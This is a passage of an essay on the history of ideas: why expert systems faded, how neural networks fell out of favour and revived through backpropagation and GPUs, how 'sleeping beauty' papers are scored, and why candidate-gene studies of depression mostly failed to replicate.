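Gill's study has no comparison group, and ordinary business software of the period may have fallen out of use at a similar rate. Calling the causes managerial may also understate the technology's faults. A system that becomes unusable when its developer leaves, for example because no one else understands its rules, has a design problem.

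Nurminen, Karonen and Hätönen (2002), in *What makes expert systems survive over 10 years*, followed eight systems that Nokia's research centre had started between 1986 and 1990. They had helped to develop the systems and chose the most influential ones, so the sample favours survivors. Five were still in use in some form, although the researchers were unsure about two of those.

The programs that survived were often no longer expert systems. One was meant to capture the design rules of experienced radio engineers. The prototype was fairly easy to build, but the rules proved very hard to keep up to date, and only its graphical interface stayed in use, rewritten in an ordinary programming language. Another began as a tool to automate project planning and became a popular way to draw and edit plans by hand. The telephone exchange configurator most like XCON worked for years and went out of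 use when Nokia sold fewer fixed exchanges.

### What lasted

Rules lasted as a component of other software. Oracle and other database companies built rule processing into their products, and Senator traces a line from OPS5, a language used for XCON, to the commercial tool ART and then to CLIPS, which NASA developed in the mid-1980s. The Rete algorithm, which Charles Forgy devised at Carnegie Mellon for the OPS languages, keeps track of which rules' conditions are partly met, so the engine doesn't have to check every rule each time a fact changes. Business rules engines, which banks and insurers use to apply lending and claims policies, still use descendants of Rete. Hospital software that warns about drug interactions also applies explicit rules, though it is usually not called an expert system.

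Research on how to represent knowledge also continued. Marvin Minsky's "frames" describe a type of object by its usual properties, which narrower types inherit. They closely resemble the classes in object-oriented programming, though programmers developed those at around the same time. Douglas Lenat's Cyc project, the largest attempt to write down common sense, is still running as a private company and has about 30 million rules. Lenat expected Cyc to eventually have enough rules to learn the rest by reading, but it never reached that point.

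The broader claim did not last. XCON needed thousands of rules for one narrow job, so a few hundred were not enough for every profession. Shells and Lisp machines disappeared as separate businesses, although the leading companies survived for many years. Other firms bought Carnegie Group in 1998 and Inference in 1999, and IntelliCorp sold its assets in 2019.

Expert systems lasted in the sense used here, because people still use their methods under other names. As an investment in 1985, they were mostly a bandwagon. Shares in a Lisp machine company would have lost most of their value, although someone who had learned the rule-based techniques could have used them in ordinary software.

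### What an observer could have seen in 1985

The easiest thing to count was how many expert systems were in regular use outside the laboratories that built them. At the 1984 AAAI conference, an audience member asked a panel to name successful systems other than R1 and said he could see none. John McDermott named several but admitted that he did not know how much their owners used them or how much money they saved. *Time* later wrote that for several years XCON was the only commercial system by which companies could judge the technology.

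The cost of maintenance was also visible at the time. In 1984, Polit wrote that maintenance was probably an expert system's largest cost and described DEC's training for it, a fourteen-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship. An observer could have asked each vendor's customers how many rules they had changed in the past year, who had changed them, and whether they had bought a second system.

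Such checks would have shown that the claims went beyond the evidence, but not that the industry would fail. A few years earlier, relational databases, which store information in linked tables, had also begun with bold claims, university prototypes and start-ups, but they became standard in nearly every large company. The difference was probably that skills learned on one database carried over to the next, whereas every expert system needed new rules from new experts.

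Some publications at the time carried warnings. *Expert Systems* (1983), a report for members of the Butler Cox Foundation, described the programs' reasoning as rudimentary, and Polit cautioned readers against inflated expectations. At the 1984 panel, published as *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985), Drew McDermott of Yale (not the McDermott who designed XCON) described a worst case for the next five years, which he thought unlikely. The self-driving vehicles and every start-up would fail, the Fifth Generation would achieve nothing, large companies would lose interest, and researchers would rename their projects to get funding.

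Events only partly matched the description, although Haigh writes that they matched it. The vehicle project ended and many researchers relabeled their work, but Japan kept paying until 1992 and several of the start-ups survived for another decade or more.

On the same panel, Roger Schank, also of Yale, worried that large companies were setting up AI groups with people who in many cases had only read a book about AI. When the groups failed to deliver, he said, the companies' executives would complain to senior officials. A funding official had also told him that the agency had more money than researchers to give it to.

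Two panelists were more hopeful. Ron Ohlander of DARPA expected a shakeout among companies, which happened, but he also expected government funding to be sustained, and it was not. John McDermott doubted that the field would lose support because of disappointment, since he thought people who found out what the systems could not do would simply become better informed.

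## Neural networks before 2012

Expert systems belonged to symbolic AI, in which people write the rules a program follows. Neural networks are an older, rival approach. They consist of many simple units joined by connections, and they learn from examples by changing the strengths of those connections. Most researchers abandoned neural networks in the late 1960s, and many did so again from the mid-1990s. Neural networks became popular again in 2012, and today's language models are built from them.

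### The perceptron

In 1958 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt described a learning machine called the perceptron. Its trainable part is a unit that multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and fires if the sum exceeds a threshold. With inputs *x*₁ and *x*₂, weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ and threshold *θ*, it fires when

*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ > *θ*.

The unit learns only from mistakes. If it fires when it should have stayed silent, the learning rule subtracts each input from its weight and raises the threshold by 1. If it stays silent when it should have fired, the rule adds each input to its weight and lowers the threshold by 1. Suppose the unit has to learn "and", which means firing only when both inputs are 1, and starts with weights of 1 and 1 and a threshold of 0.5:

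| Input | Sum | Threshold | Fires? | Should fire? | New weights | New threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0.5 | yes | no | 0, 1 | 1.5 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1.5 | no | yes | 1, 2 | 0.5 |
| (0, 1) | 2 | 0.5 | yes | no | 1, 1 | 1.5 |

After three corrections, only (1, 1) exceeds the threshold, so the unit has learned the task. Rosenblatt showed that if any weights can do a task, the rule finds suitable ones after a finite number of corrections.

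For some tasks, no such weights exist. One is "exclusive-or", where the unit should fire when exactly one input is 1. If the four possible inputs are the corners of a square, the unit should fire at two opposite corners, (1, 0) and (0, 1), but not at the other two. A single unit can only divide the square with a straight line, and no straight line separates one pair of opposite corners from the other. The same result follows from algebra. Not firing at (0, 0) requires *θ* ≥ 0, and firing at (1, 0) and (0, 1) requires *w*₁ > *θ* and *w*₂ > *θ*. Then *w*₁ + *w*₂ > 2*θ* ≥ *θ*, so the unit also fires at (1, 1), where it should not.

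One extra unit between the inputs and the output, called a hidden unit, solves the problem. This unit fires only at (1, 1) and subtracts 2 from the output unit's sum. With input weights of 1 and a threshold of 0.5, the output unit receives 1 at (1, 0) and at (0, 1), and 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 at (1, 1). A person can choose these numbers by hand, but the perceptron rule cannot find them, because it requires the correct output for each unit and the examples give it only for the output unit.

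### Claims and press coverage

The US Office of Naval Research (ONR) paid for Rosenblatt's work and announced it in Washington in July 1958. He demonstrated a simulation that learned to tell whether a square was on the left or right of its field of view and was correct 97 times out of 100. *The New York Times* reported that the Navy expected the machine to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence".

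The sociologist Mikel Olazaran interviewed many of the participants for his doctoral thesis, *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (1991), in which he points out how little the demonstration required. The perceptron compared patterns by how much they overlapped on its grid of sensors, so it could tell left from right without recognising that two squares in different places had the same shape. Rosenblatt knew this, and his 1962 book lists fifteen unsolved problems, including how to train more than one layer of connections. But he had also written in 1959 of "a machine which is capable of having original ideas", so the hype didn't come only from the newspapers.

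Hype alone doesn't explain why the perceptron lost support, because there was plenty of hype about symbolic AI too. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, a leader of symbolic AI at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), as expecting a machine with average human intelligence within three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it. A researcher whose robot the article featured told Olazaran that it was a good article in some ways and had brought his group a lot of notoriety.

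### What Minsky and Papert proved

Minsky and his MIT colleague Seymour Papert spent several years working out what perceptrons cannot do, and published *Perceptrons* in 1969. They studied machines with a fixed first layer, in which each unit takes part of a picture as input, followed by one trainable unit that combines the first layer's outputs. They calculated how many points of the picture a first-layer unit must receive for the machine to perform a given task.

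One test was parity, or whether the number of lit points is odd. With two points this is exclusive-or. Minsky and Papert proved that computing parity requires at least one unit connected to every point. Rosenblatt's Mark I machine had 400 sensors and connected at most 40 of them to any one unit, so it could not compute parity. Another test was connectedness, or whether all the lit points belong to one figure. On a grid of 100 × 100 points, some units would need connections to many hundreds of points, and that number grows with the grid.

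The proofs are sound, but their importance is debatable. People can't tell at a glance whether a page has 31 dots or 32, so the inability to compute parity is a weak objection to a model of vision. Connectedness matters more, since Rosenblatt counted separating a figure from its background among the problems that baffled him most.

Minsky and Papert proved nothing comparable about networks with several trainable layers. They offered an "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile" and called it important to confirm or reject that judgement. Many readers still took the book as proof that neural networks in general were a dead end. Papert later blamed this on a culture that wanted universal verdicts, and said that more than half of the book favoured perceptrons. Minsky had been less apologetic in 1981, before interest in neural networks revived. He told a journalist that several thousand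 papers had appeared before the book "put a stop to those".

### The money had already moved

Little neural network research remained by 1969, when Minsky and Papert's *Perceptrons* was published. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford, one of the three main projects, had left the field around 1965. Widrow told Olazaran that they had "tried, and tried, and tried" to train several layers. The group at the Stanford Research Institute also failed to do this and was running out of money. By 1966 it had hired one of Minsky's students and was moving to a symbolic robotics project, which ARPA later funded.

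Rosenblatt carried on without large grants. Marvin Denicoff, who managed research funding at ONR, recalled that ONR typically had $40,000 or $50,000 to give, while ARPA could give millions. He was certain that Rosenblatt was already failing to attract more money well before the book came out. Congress then began to demand direct military uses from Pentagon research, and a Cornell colleague said that Rosenblatt's remaining grants disappeared. Rosenblatt died in a boating accident in 1971.

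Olazaran (1996), in *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, argues that *Perceptrons* came to be seen as a refutation because of the rise of symbolic AI, which had its own funding and authority. His method rules out technical merit as an explanation from the start because it treats merit as something the winners define. His interviews support a more mixed account. Widrow and the Stanford Research Institute researchers all said they left neural networks partly because they could not train several layers. Nils Nilsson, one of those researchers, gave this as the main reason in Discover's *We Almost Gave Up On Building Artificial Brains*. They were explaining their own decisions decades later, and a technical reason is more flattering than a lost grant, but the difficulty was real, and Rosenblatt had described it in print at the time.

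*Perceptrons* did more to discourage people from returning to neural networks than to drive them away. In *One AI or Many?*, on The Daily Papert, Papert mocks the popular story as a fairy tale about two sister sciences in which he is a character. Still, researchers who stayed with networks in the 1970s remembered hostility as well as technical difficulty.

One learning rule from the first wave stayed in use throughout. Widrow and his student Marcian Hoff had devised it to adjust weights so as to reduce the average squared error. Engineers, few of whom would have called their work neural network research, used it in antennas that suppress jamming, and later to cancel echoes on telephone lines and correct distortion in modems.

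### Backpropagation and the revival

In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised a way to train hidden units, called backpropagation. It replaces the all-or-nothing threshold with a smooth curve, so that a small change in any weight slightly changes the output. For a chain of one input *x*, one hidden unit *h* and one output *y*,

*h* = *σ*(*wx*) and *y* = *σ*(*vh*), where *σ*(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)).

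If the correct output is *t* and the error is *E* = ½(*y* − *t*)², then

∂*E*/∂*v* = (*y* − *t*) · *y*(1 − *y*) · *h*

∂*E*/∂*w* = (*y* − *t*) · *y*(1 − *y*) · *v* · *h*(1 − *h*) · *x*.

Both lines start with the same two factors, so the program calculates them once at the output and passes them backwards. With *x*, *w*, *v* and *t* all equal to 1, *y* is 0.675 and the two results are −0.052 and −0.014. Both are negative, so increasing either weight reduces the error, and the program increases each weight in proportion to the size of its result.

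Backpropagation revived the field by providing the missing method for training hidden units, which let networks learn exclusive-or and much more. By the late 1990s, machines that used a network developed by Yann LeCun's group at AT&T were reading a substantial share of American bank cheques.

### The second loss of interest

Backpropagation worked badly in networks with many layers. Each layer multiplies the signal by another factor like *v* · *h*(1 − *h*), where *v* is a weight and *h* is a unit's output, and *h*(1 − *h*) is never more than a quarter. With weights of about 1, ten more layers weaken the signal at least a millionfold, so the first layers hardly learn.

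Support vector machines became popular after 1995. A support vector machine separates two classes of examples with the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them. Its training always reaches the best solution for the chosen settings, whereas a neural network's result depends on its starting weights and on many choices that experts made by feel. Support vector machines often did better than neural networks on the data sets of the time, which typically had a few thousand examples.

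On handwritten digits, where networks had plenty of examples, the two were close. LeCun's group made a standard test of 10,000 digits, and published results on it include these:

| System | Year | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, a neural network | 1998 | 0.95% |
| Best support vector machine in the same comparison | 1998 | 0.8% |
| Best combination of networks in the same comparison | 1998 | 0.7% |
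| Improved support vector machine | 2002 | 0.56% |
| Neural network from Microsoft | 2003 | 0.4% |

Researchers' opinion of networks fell much further than these results justified. Patrice Simard and his colleagues at Microsoft, who built the 2003 network, recalled that in 2000 the organisers of Neural Information Processing Systems (NIPS), a leading machine-learning conference, had found that papers with "neural networks" in the title were less likely to be accepted. Weaker papers may have used the phrase more often, so the correlation doesn't prove prejudice, but it does show how unfashionable the subject had become.

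Citation counts can hide a decline like this one. *Neurons spike back* (Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, 2018) compared citations to 106,278 publications on neural networks with citations to 65,522 on symbolic AI. It also mapped the 100 most cited authors in papers that mention artificial intelligence, and they fell into two separate clusters, which supports the idea of two rival camps. But after 1995 neural networks competed mainly with other methods of learning from data, which the search terms for the symbolic literature leave out. Networks could therefore gain on symbolic AI in this comparison while losing ground to support vector machines.

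A few groups kept going, including those of Hinton in Toronto, LeCun in New York, Yoshua Bengio in Montreal and Jürgen Schmidhuber in Switzerland. In 2004 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research started a small programme under Hinton that paid for researchers in several countries to meet and work together. In 2006 Hinton and two colleagues published a way to train a deep network one layer at a time. Their network misclassified 1.25% of the digits, against 1.4% for a standard support vector machine. Researchers in the programme increasingly called their subject deep learning.

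Most of the field changed its mind about neural networks in 2012, after a yearly contest called ImageNet. Entrants had to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, and an answer counted as wrong if the correct category was not among a program's five guesses. The winner's error rate was 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton entered a combination of neural networks that had an error rate of 15.3%, while the runner-up's was 26.2%. Within a few years nearly every entrant used neural networks.

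### Why it took so long

Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, blames much of the delay on computers. An idea wins the hardware lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Training a network mostly means multiplying large tables of numbers. Ordinary processors were slow at this because they handle instructions one after another and fetch the numbers from memory through a narrow channel. Many parallel machines of the 1980s were designed for logic programs. Lisp and the logic language Prolog were also awkward for programming networks.

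Graphics processors (GPUs), which engineers developed for images and video games, do thousands of simple multiplications at once. According to Hooker, a 2012 Google project used 16,000 processor cores to learn to recognise cats, and a 2013 paper did the same task with two cores and four GPUs.

She admits that it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware, but Dan Cireşan and colleagues in Schmidhuber's laboratory came close to testing this for neural networks in 2010. They trained a plain network by ordinary backpropagation, using GPUs and many artificially distorted copies of the training digits. Its error rate was 0.35%, lower than any earlier system's. The algorithm was more than twenty years old, so computing power and extra data were enough for it to succeed on this task.

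Other changes also contributed to the 2012 ImageNet result. The winning network had about 60 million adjustable numbers, roughly a thousand times as many as LeNet-5, and learned from 1.2 million labelled photographs, a collection that did not exist before 2009. It also used a simpler kind of unit, which avoids much of the fading of the training signal as it passes back through the layers, and dropout, which randomly switches units off during training so that the network doesn't simply memorise its examples.

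The first decline is harder to blame on hardware, because in 1965 none of the three groups had a method for training hidden units, and a faster computer would not have given them one. The mathematics was available, though. Hooker dates backpropagation to 1963, and Paul Werbos described it in a 1974 thesis that few people noticed. Researchers who used all-or-nothing units could not have applied it directly, because most small changes to such a unit's weights don't change its output. Someone still had to connect the mathematics to neural networks, and few people were trying because the field was so unpopular. Social dismissal therefore probably explains more of the delay after 1970 than of the original decline.

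Hooker warns that specialised chips make the hardware lottery worse, and *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same concern about chips designed for today's language models. Funders may struggle to judge such explanations because anyone with a failed idea can blame the hardware. For example, capsule networks, which were designed to recognise objects from unfamiliar angles, run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on GPUs. That could be why few people use them, or they may not be good enough.

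### Sleeping beauties

Bibliometricians call a paper that attracts little notice for years and then many citations a sleeping beauty. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, introduced a score for it, the beauty coefficient. Let *c*(*t*) be the citations a paper receives *t* years after publication, and let *m* be the year of its highest count. Draw a straight line *ℓ*(*t*) from *c*(0) to *c*(*m*). The score adds up how far the real count lies below the line each year, relative to the count itself:

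*B* = sum over *t* = 0, …, *m* of (*ℓ*(*t*) − *c*(*t*)) / max(1, *c*(*t*)).

Suppose a paper receives 0, 1, 1, 2, 2 and then 10 citations, which is its peak. The line rises by 2 a year, so

*B* = 0 + (2 − 1)/1 + (4 − 1)/1 + (6 − 2)/2 + (8 − 2)/2 + 0 = 9.

A paper whose citations peak in its first year scores 0. A paper that gets no citations in its first year, then one a year until it peaks at 100 in year 50, scores 2,401. A paper's awakening year is the year when its citation count is furthest from the line, which is year 4 in the first example.

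Ke and colleagues scored 22 million papers for delayed recognition and found no natural boundary between sleeping beauties and ordinary papers. Among physics papers with scores above about 22, their fitted curve implies that scores ten times as high are roughly 22 times as rare. When they shuffled the citations at random, keeping their order in time, the highest physics score was 30, whereas a real 1951 paper scored 1,722. They conclude that delayed recognition is not exceptional, while *"Smart Girls" versus "Sleeping Beauties" in the Sciences* (2016) calls it more or less rare. Much of that disagreement is about where to set the cutoff, and *Delayed Recognition; the Co-citation Perspective* (2020) points out that the scoring formula leaves that choice to the user.

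The score measures only a single paper's climb to its highest citation peak, so it fits neural networks poorly as a field. The field was popular around 1960 and again around 1990, and a single straight line would count both waves as part of one long sleep. A paper also can't get a high score until its citations have risen. Ke and colleagues note that standard citation models can't predict delayed recognition, because in those models a paper that starts slowly never catches up.

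### What an observer could have known

In 1970 a funder could have read both sides of the dispute. David Block, who had worked with Rosenblatt, published a review that year complaining that Minsky and Papert had treated an interim model as the final one. A careful reader of *Perceptrons* could see that its theorems covered only networks with one trainable layer and that its verdict on deeper networks was a guess. Researchers had known since at least 1961, when J. K. Hawkins reviewed the field, that networks with hidden units could in principle compute any logical function.

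The same reader would have known that three capable groups had failed to train such networks. Marshall Yovits, who had managed Rosenblatt's funding at ONR, thought a larger machine would have been pointless, and he was probably right. The evidence supported paying a few people to work on the training problem, but not building large machines. Nobody could have known that the networks would take another four decades to outperform competing methods.

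The signs were better in 2000. Networks read cheques commercially, a general training method existed, and the gap on handwriting was a few digits in a thousand. Observers could also see that larger data sets would favour networks. A standard support vector machine compares training examples with one another, so doubling the data increases the work roughly fourfold or more, but it only doubles the work of one pass through a network's training data. Anyone who expected both data and computing power to keep growing had a reason to keep backing networks, though they would still have been guessing about the labelled photographs and the GPUs.

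### The lines that stayed dead

Stories like this one make persistence look wiser than it usually is, because people write histories of the ideas that came back. At ONR, Denicoff often heard disappointed researchers say they needed only "one more year" or "just one more million dollars". Van Raan (2015), in *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences*, recalls his earlier finding that the longer a paper has gone almost uncited, the more rapidly its chance of ever being widely cited shrinks. As an invented example, if 100 abandoned directions each kept a group of believers and three recovered, someone who read only those three histories would find that the believers were right every time, although a believer's chance was 3%.

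In the 1960s, alongside his perceptrons, Rosenblatt tested whether a rat could acquire a memory through an injection of material from a trained rat's brain. ONR paid for this research too. Most attempts to reproduce such transfers failed, and researchers abandoned the idea in the 1970s, apart from occasional experiments on simpler animals. In 1970 neural networks and memory transfer were both unfashionable and short of results, but engineers were already using Widrow's learning rule in antennas and telephone equipment, while nobody was using memory transfer outside the laboratory.

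## Candidate genes in behavioural genetics

Unlike neural networks, which were underrated, the candidate-gene method was much worse than its reputation suggested. It was for years the most popular way of linking genes with behaviour, and researchers published thousands of papers using it to study depression and related traits. Most of the links they reported were probably false. It was still worth asking which genes make people differ from one another, and other methods have since made progress on that question.

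### Heritability and guessing at genes

Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait, within a given population, that goes with genetic differences between people. Researchers usually estimate it from twins. Identical twins share nearly all their DNA, while fraternal twins share on average half of the part that varies. If both kinds of twins grow up in equally similar surroundings, then

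heritability = 2 × (correlation between identical twins − correlation between fraternal twins).

If a trait's correlation were 0.40 between identical twins and 0.22 between fraternal twins, doubling the difference would give a heritability estimate of 36%. *Epigenetic Modifications of Major Depressive Disorder* (2016) reports an estimate of 37% for depression, with a 95% confidence interval of 31% to 42%, based on five twin studies of more than 21,000 people. A heritability estimate doesn't identify the genes involved or show whether there are five or five thousand.

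In the 1990s, testing the whole genome in large numbers of people cost too much, so researchers guessed which genes might matter. In a candidate-gene study, they choose a gene that seems biologically relevant, pick one place where people's DNA differs, and compare how common each version is in people with and without the trait. *The Golden Age of Behavior Genetics* (2022) lists such studies of intelligence, education, income and voting.

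The serotonin transporter gene was the obvious candidate for depression because many antidepressants block the transporter, a protein that carries serotonin back into the nerve cells that released it. One stretch of the gene, called 5-HTTLPR, comes in a short and a long version, and the short one leads cells to make less transporter. Border, Johnson and colleagues (2019) note in *No Support for Historical Candidate Gene or Candidate Gene-by-Interaction Hypotheses* that the difference in length was also fairly easy to measure at the time.

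Studies like these usually report an odds ratio. Suppose the short version makes up 45% of the copies in depressed people and 43% in everyone else. The odds ratio is (0.45/0.55) / (0.43/0.57) = 1.08, and a ratio of 1 would mean no link. *The Genetics of Major Depression* cites a pooled estimate of 1.09 for 5-HTTLPR and calculates that a single study would need about 9,600 people to have an 80% chance of detecting it, but candidate-gene studies typically had fewer than a thousand.

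### Caspi's study of stress and depression

By the early 2000s, some studies had linked the short version of the serotonin transporter gene to depression and others had not. In 2003, Avshalom Caspi, Terrie Moffitt and colleagues proposed in *Science* that the short version might raise the risk mainly in people under stress. This would be a gene-by-environment interaction, in which a gene's effect depends on a person's circumstances. The idea was reasonable, since twin studies had suggested that people with a high genetic risk of depression were more sensitive to severe stress.

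Caspi's team studied 847 New Zealanders whom researchers had followed since early childhood. They counted each person's stressful events between the ages of 21 and 26, such as losing a job or a relationship, and assessed depression at 26. The gene had no clear effect by itself. But among people with four or more stressful events, 33% of those with at least one short copy of the gene had been depressed in the past year, compared with 17% of those with two long copies. Scientific American reported that one gene more than doubled the chance of becoming depressed in response to stress.

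That contrast rested on about 120 people who had gone through four or more events. Only 29 of them had two long copies, so the 17% was five people. Two more cases among those 29 would have cut the gap from 16 percentage points to 9. The team did also find the pattern when they looked at childhood maltreatment and at reports from people who knew the participants, and they advised against drawing clinical conclusions until others had replicated it.

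Other researchers took up the idea quickly. Border and colleagues counted more than 8,000 citations of the paper by July 2018. Dick, Agrawal and colleagues (2015), in *Candidate Gene–Environment Interaction Research*, credit the boom partly to the prominence of the early papers, cheap genetic tests and funders' encouragement. The work also gave people on opposite sides of the nature–nurture debate a shared project. A psychologist who already had data on stress could add a single genetic test, which made the approach a portable package in Fujimura's sense.

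*Vulnerability or Sensitivity to the Environment* found 315 papers published between January 2002 and January 2015 on gene-by-environment interactions in human behaviour. They covered only 34 genes. Depending on the type of environment, 67% to 83% of the studies reported a significant interaction. About 70% of the papers used samples that also appeared in other papers, so the literature contained far fewer independent tests than its size implied.

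### Conflicting meta-analyses

Meta-analyses pool the results of many studies to settle questions that small studies can't, but they disagreed about whether 5-HTTLPR and stress interact in depression. In 2009 a team led by Munafò pooled five studies and found no interaction. A larger meta-analysis from the same year and the main later ones are below. The figures come mostly from *The serotonin theory of depression*, a review of reviews, and *Much Touted Depression Risk Gene May Not Add to Risk After All*, published by the US National Institute of Mental Health.

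| Team | Year | Studies | People | Interaction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risch | 2009 | 14 | 14,250 | No |
| Karg | 2011 | 54 | 40,749 | Yes (*p* = 0.00002) |
| Sharpley | 2014 | 81 | 55,269 | Yes (*p* = 0.0000009) |
| Bleys | 2018 | 51 | 51,449 | Yes (odds ratio 1.18) |
| Culverhouse | 2018 | 31 | 38,802 | No (odds ratio 1.05) |

Defenders of the hypothesis objected that the 2009 reviews had left out most of the published studies, and that those were more often positive. Karg's team included them all and found the interaction, but it disappeared when they kept only the studies Risch's team had used, so the dispute was about which studies to count.

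Including every published study is an improvement only if researchers publish null results as readily as positive ones. Five of the six studies on Karg's list with more than 2,000 people found no interaction, which is a reason to doubt that they do. Culverhouse's team avoided the problem by fixing its analysis in advance and having each research group run it on its original data, whether or not the group had published that result. *Collaborative meta-analysis finds no evidence of a strong interaction* (2018) concludes that any real interaction must be modest and visible "only in limited situations".

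The two 2018 results are closer than they look. Culverhouse's 95% confidence interval ran from 0.91 to 1.21, which includes Bleys's 1.18. That interval is consistent with a small interaction, but not with a gene that doubles the effect of stress.

### First reports and replications

In 2011, Laramie Duncan and Matthew Keller reviewed all 103 psychiatric studies of interactions between candidate genes and environments that were published from 2000 to 2009. They found that 96% of the first reports of an interaction were statistically significant, but only 27% of replication attempts were. The median study had 345 people.

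Duncan and Keller also found that replication attempts that found no effect had larger samples than those with positive results. If the interactions were real, larger studies should have found them more often. One would expect this pattern if small studies were mostly published when chance had given them a striking result. They couldn't establish which of the 27% were true, since researchers can also report replications selectively.

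Researchers also had many ways to get a positive result from one data set. They could choose among several measures of stress and depression, and could group people with one short copy either with those who had two or with those who had none. *I Just Ran a Thousand Analyses* concludes that chance findings from such choices probably explain part of the inconsistency in this literature.

When replications failed, some researchers narrowed the hypothesis. *Conceptual Issues in Psychiatric Gene-Environment Interaction Research*, a letter replying to Duncan and Keller, argued that supposed risk versions of genes often make people more responsive to good surroundings as well as bad ones. *Financial difficulties but not other types of recent negative life events* found a strong interaction for money troubles but none for relationship problems. *Time moderates the interplay between 5-HTTLPR and stress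 on depression risk* found an interaction only for chronic stress. Any of these could be true, but each extra condition creates another chance of a false positive and leaves fewer people in each group, so each needed a new and larger test.

### How likely a positive result is to be true

A result can be statistically significant and still almost certainly false. The argument became widely known through John Ioannidis, a medical researcher, in 2005. Let *π* be the share of tested hypotheses that are true, *w* the power (the chance that a study detects a true effect) and *α* the significance threshold (the chance that it reports an effect that doesn't exist). Suppose researchers test *N* hypotheses. Of the *πN* true ones, *wπN* give positive results. Of the (1 − *π*)*N* false ones, *α*(1 − *π*)*N* do. The probability that a positive result is true is the first number divided by the total:

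probability = *wπ* / (*wπ* + *α*(1 − *π*)).

Suppose 1 in 1,000 hypotheses is true, and studies have 10% power and use a 5% significance threshold. If researchers test 100,000 hypotheses, they can expect to detect 10 of the 100 true ones, while 4,995 of the 99,900 false ones pass the threshold by chance. Only 10 of the 5,005 positive results, or 0.2%, would be true.

The same formula in terms of odds is easier to use:

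odds after a positive result = odds before × *w*/*α*.

With 10% power and a 5% threshold, *w*/*α* is 2, so each positive result only doubles the odds. Ten independent positive results in a row, with no failures left out, would be needed to make the claim slightly more likely true than false. Changing the assumptions changes the answer a great deal:

| Prior | Power | Threshold | Chance that a positive result is true |
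|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 5% | 0.2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 80% | 5% | 1.6% |
| 1 in 10 | 10% | 5% | 18% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10% | 0.000005% | 95% |

The main disagreement was over the prior. People have roughly 19,000 genes, so if about 19 of them have an effect that large, a prior of 1 in 1,000 is about right for a gene picked at random. Candidate-gene researchers believed they could use biology to choose much better than at random. But even if one in ten of their guesses had been right, more than four in five positive results from such weak studies would have been false.

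Early replication records were poor. Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007), in *Most Published Research Findings Are False*, cite a survey of links between gene variants and common diseases. Only six of the 166 links that researchers had studied at least three times replicated consistently.

### Border's test of the old candidates

Border and colleagues identified 18 genes that researchers had studied for depression at least ten times between 1991 and 2016. Of the studies they found, 38% had examined 5-HTTLPR. They published their analysis plan in advance and tested the genes in samples of 62,138 to 443,264 people, 621,214 in all. Much of the data came from UK Biobank, a health study of about half a million British volunteers.

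They tested the most studied variant of 16 of the genes, using eight measures of depression and, for interactions, measures of childhood trauma, adult trauma and poverty. They set a lenient threshold of 0.05/16, or about 0.003, for each test. Roughly 640 tests at that threshold would give about two positive results by chance. They found one, a tiny effect in which each copy of a variant of the gene COMT lowered symptom scores by 1.7%. None of the interactions passed. As a group, the 18 genes were no more closely linked to depression than other genes.

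Border and colleagues gave two reasons to doubt that the questionnaires in their huge sample were too crude to pick up a subtle interaction. Childhood trauma raised the odds of depression by 66% in the same data, so the questionnaires could detect known influences. The researchers also simulated a study of that size in which coin tosses decided half of the diagnoses and half of the reports of trauma. It would still almost certainly have detected any effect large enough for the small studies to detect.

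The 5-HTTLPR results came only from adults of European ancestry in UK Biobank, and Border and colleagues had to infer each person's version from neighbouring DNA, with an estimated accuracy of at least 92%. The study could also have missed an effect confined to, say, a particular kind of childhood stress. But earlier papers had reported large effects in ordinary samples, and the study rules those out. It also suggests that biological reasoning had done little to raise the prior probability that a chosen gene mattered, although Border and colleagues say the candidates were defensible choices given what people knew in the 1990s.

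The method did work in a few cases. Dick and colleagues mention genes for the enzymes that break down alcohol, which affect the risk of alcohol dependence, and a variant linked to smoking that researchers had first proposed as a candidate.

### What replaced the method

Genome-wide association studies (GWAS) test hundreds of thousands or millions of places where people commonly differ by a single letter of DNA, without first guessing which genes matter. Common variation amounts to about a million independent tests, so geneticists divide the usual threshold of 0.05 by a million, which gives 5 × 10⁻⁸, the threshold in the last row of the table above. With this threshold, a search can produce mostly true results even though the prior for each variant is very low.

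Such a strict threshold requires enormous samples, which no single laboratory can collect. Groups therefore joined consortia, ran the same analysis on their own data and pooled the results. Many consortia also publish their summary results, and Border and colleagues used such data for their largest sample.

Early GWAS were too small to find much for psychiatric disorders, and the 2016 review that reported the heritability of depression concluded that the method had failed there too. The strongest single variant in a 2018 GWAS of about 480,000 people had an odds ratio of 1.044, and a study would need some 34,100 people to have an 80% chance of detecting it even at the 5% threshold.

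Genome-wide studies found more associations as their samples grew. For schizophrenia, the main consortium reported 108 regions of the genome in 2014 and 287 in 2022. Its 2025 study of depression, which included 688,808 patients and more than four million other people, reported 697 associations. Candidate-gene findings, however, had become rarer in larger samples. That contrast is a good way to distinguish a weak signal from a false one, and it was visible by 2011.

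GWAS findings have also held up in new samples. When Border and colleagues tested the depression consortium's 16 strongest variants in UK Biobank, three passed the significance threshold, and power calculations had predicted between two and seven. *High Trans-ethnic Replicability of GWAS Results Implies Common Causal Variants* (2013) found 103 cases in which a variant discovered in Europeans had the same effect in East Asians. Chance alone could explain that many only if researchers had run about 4,000 failed attempts without reporting them.

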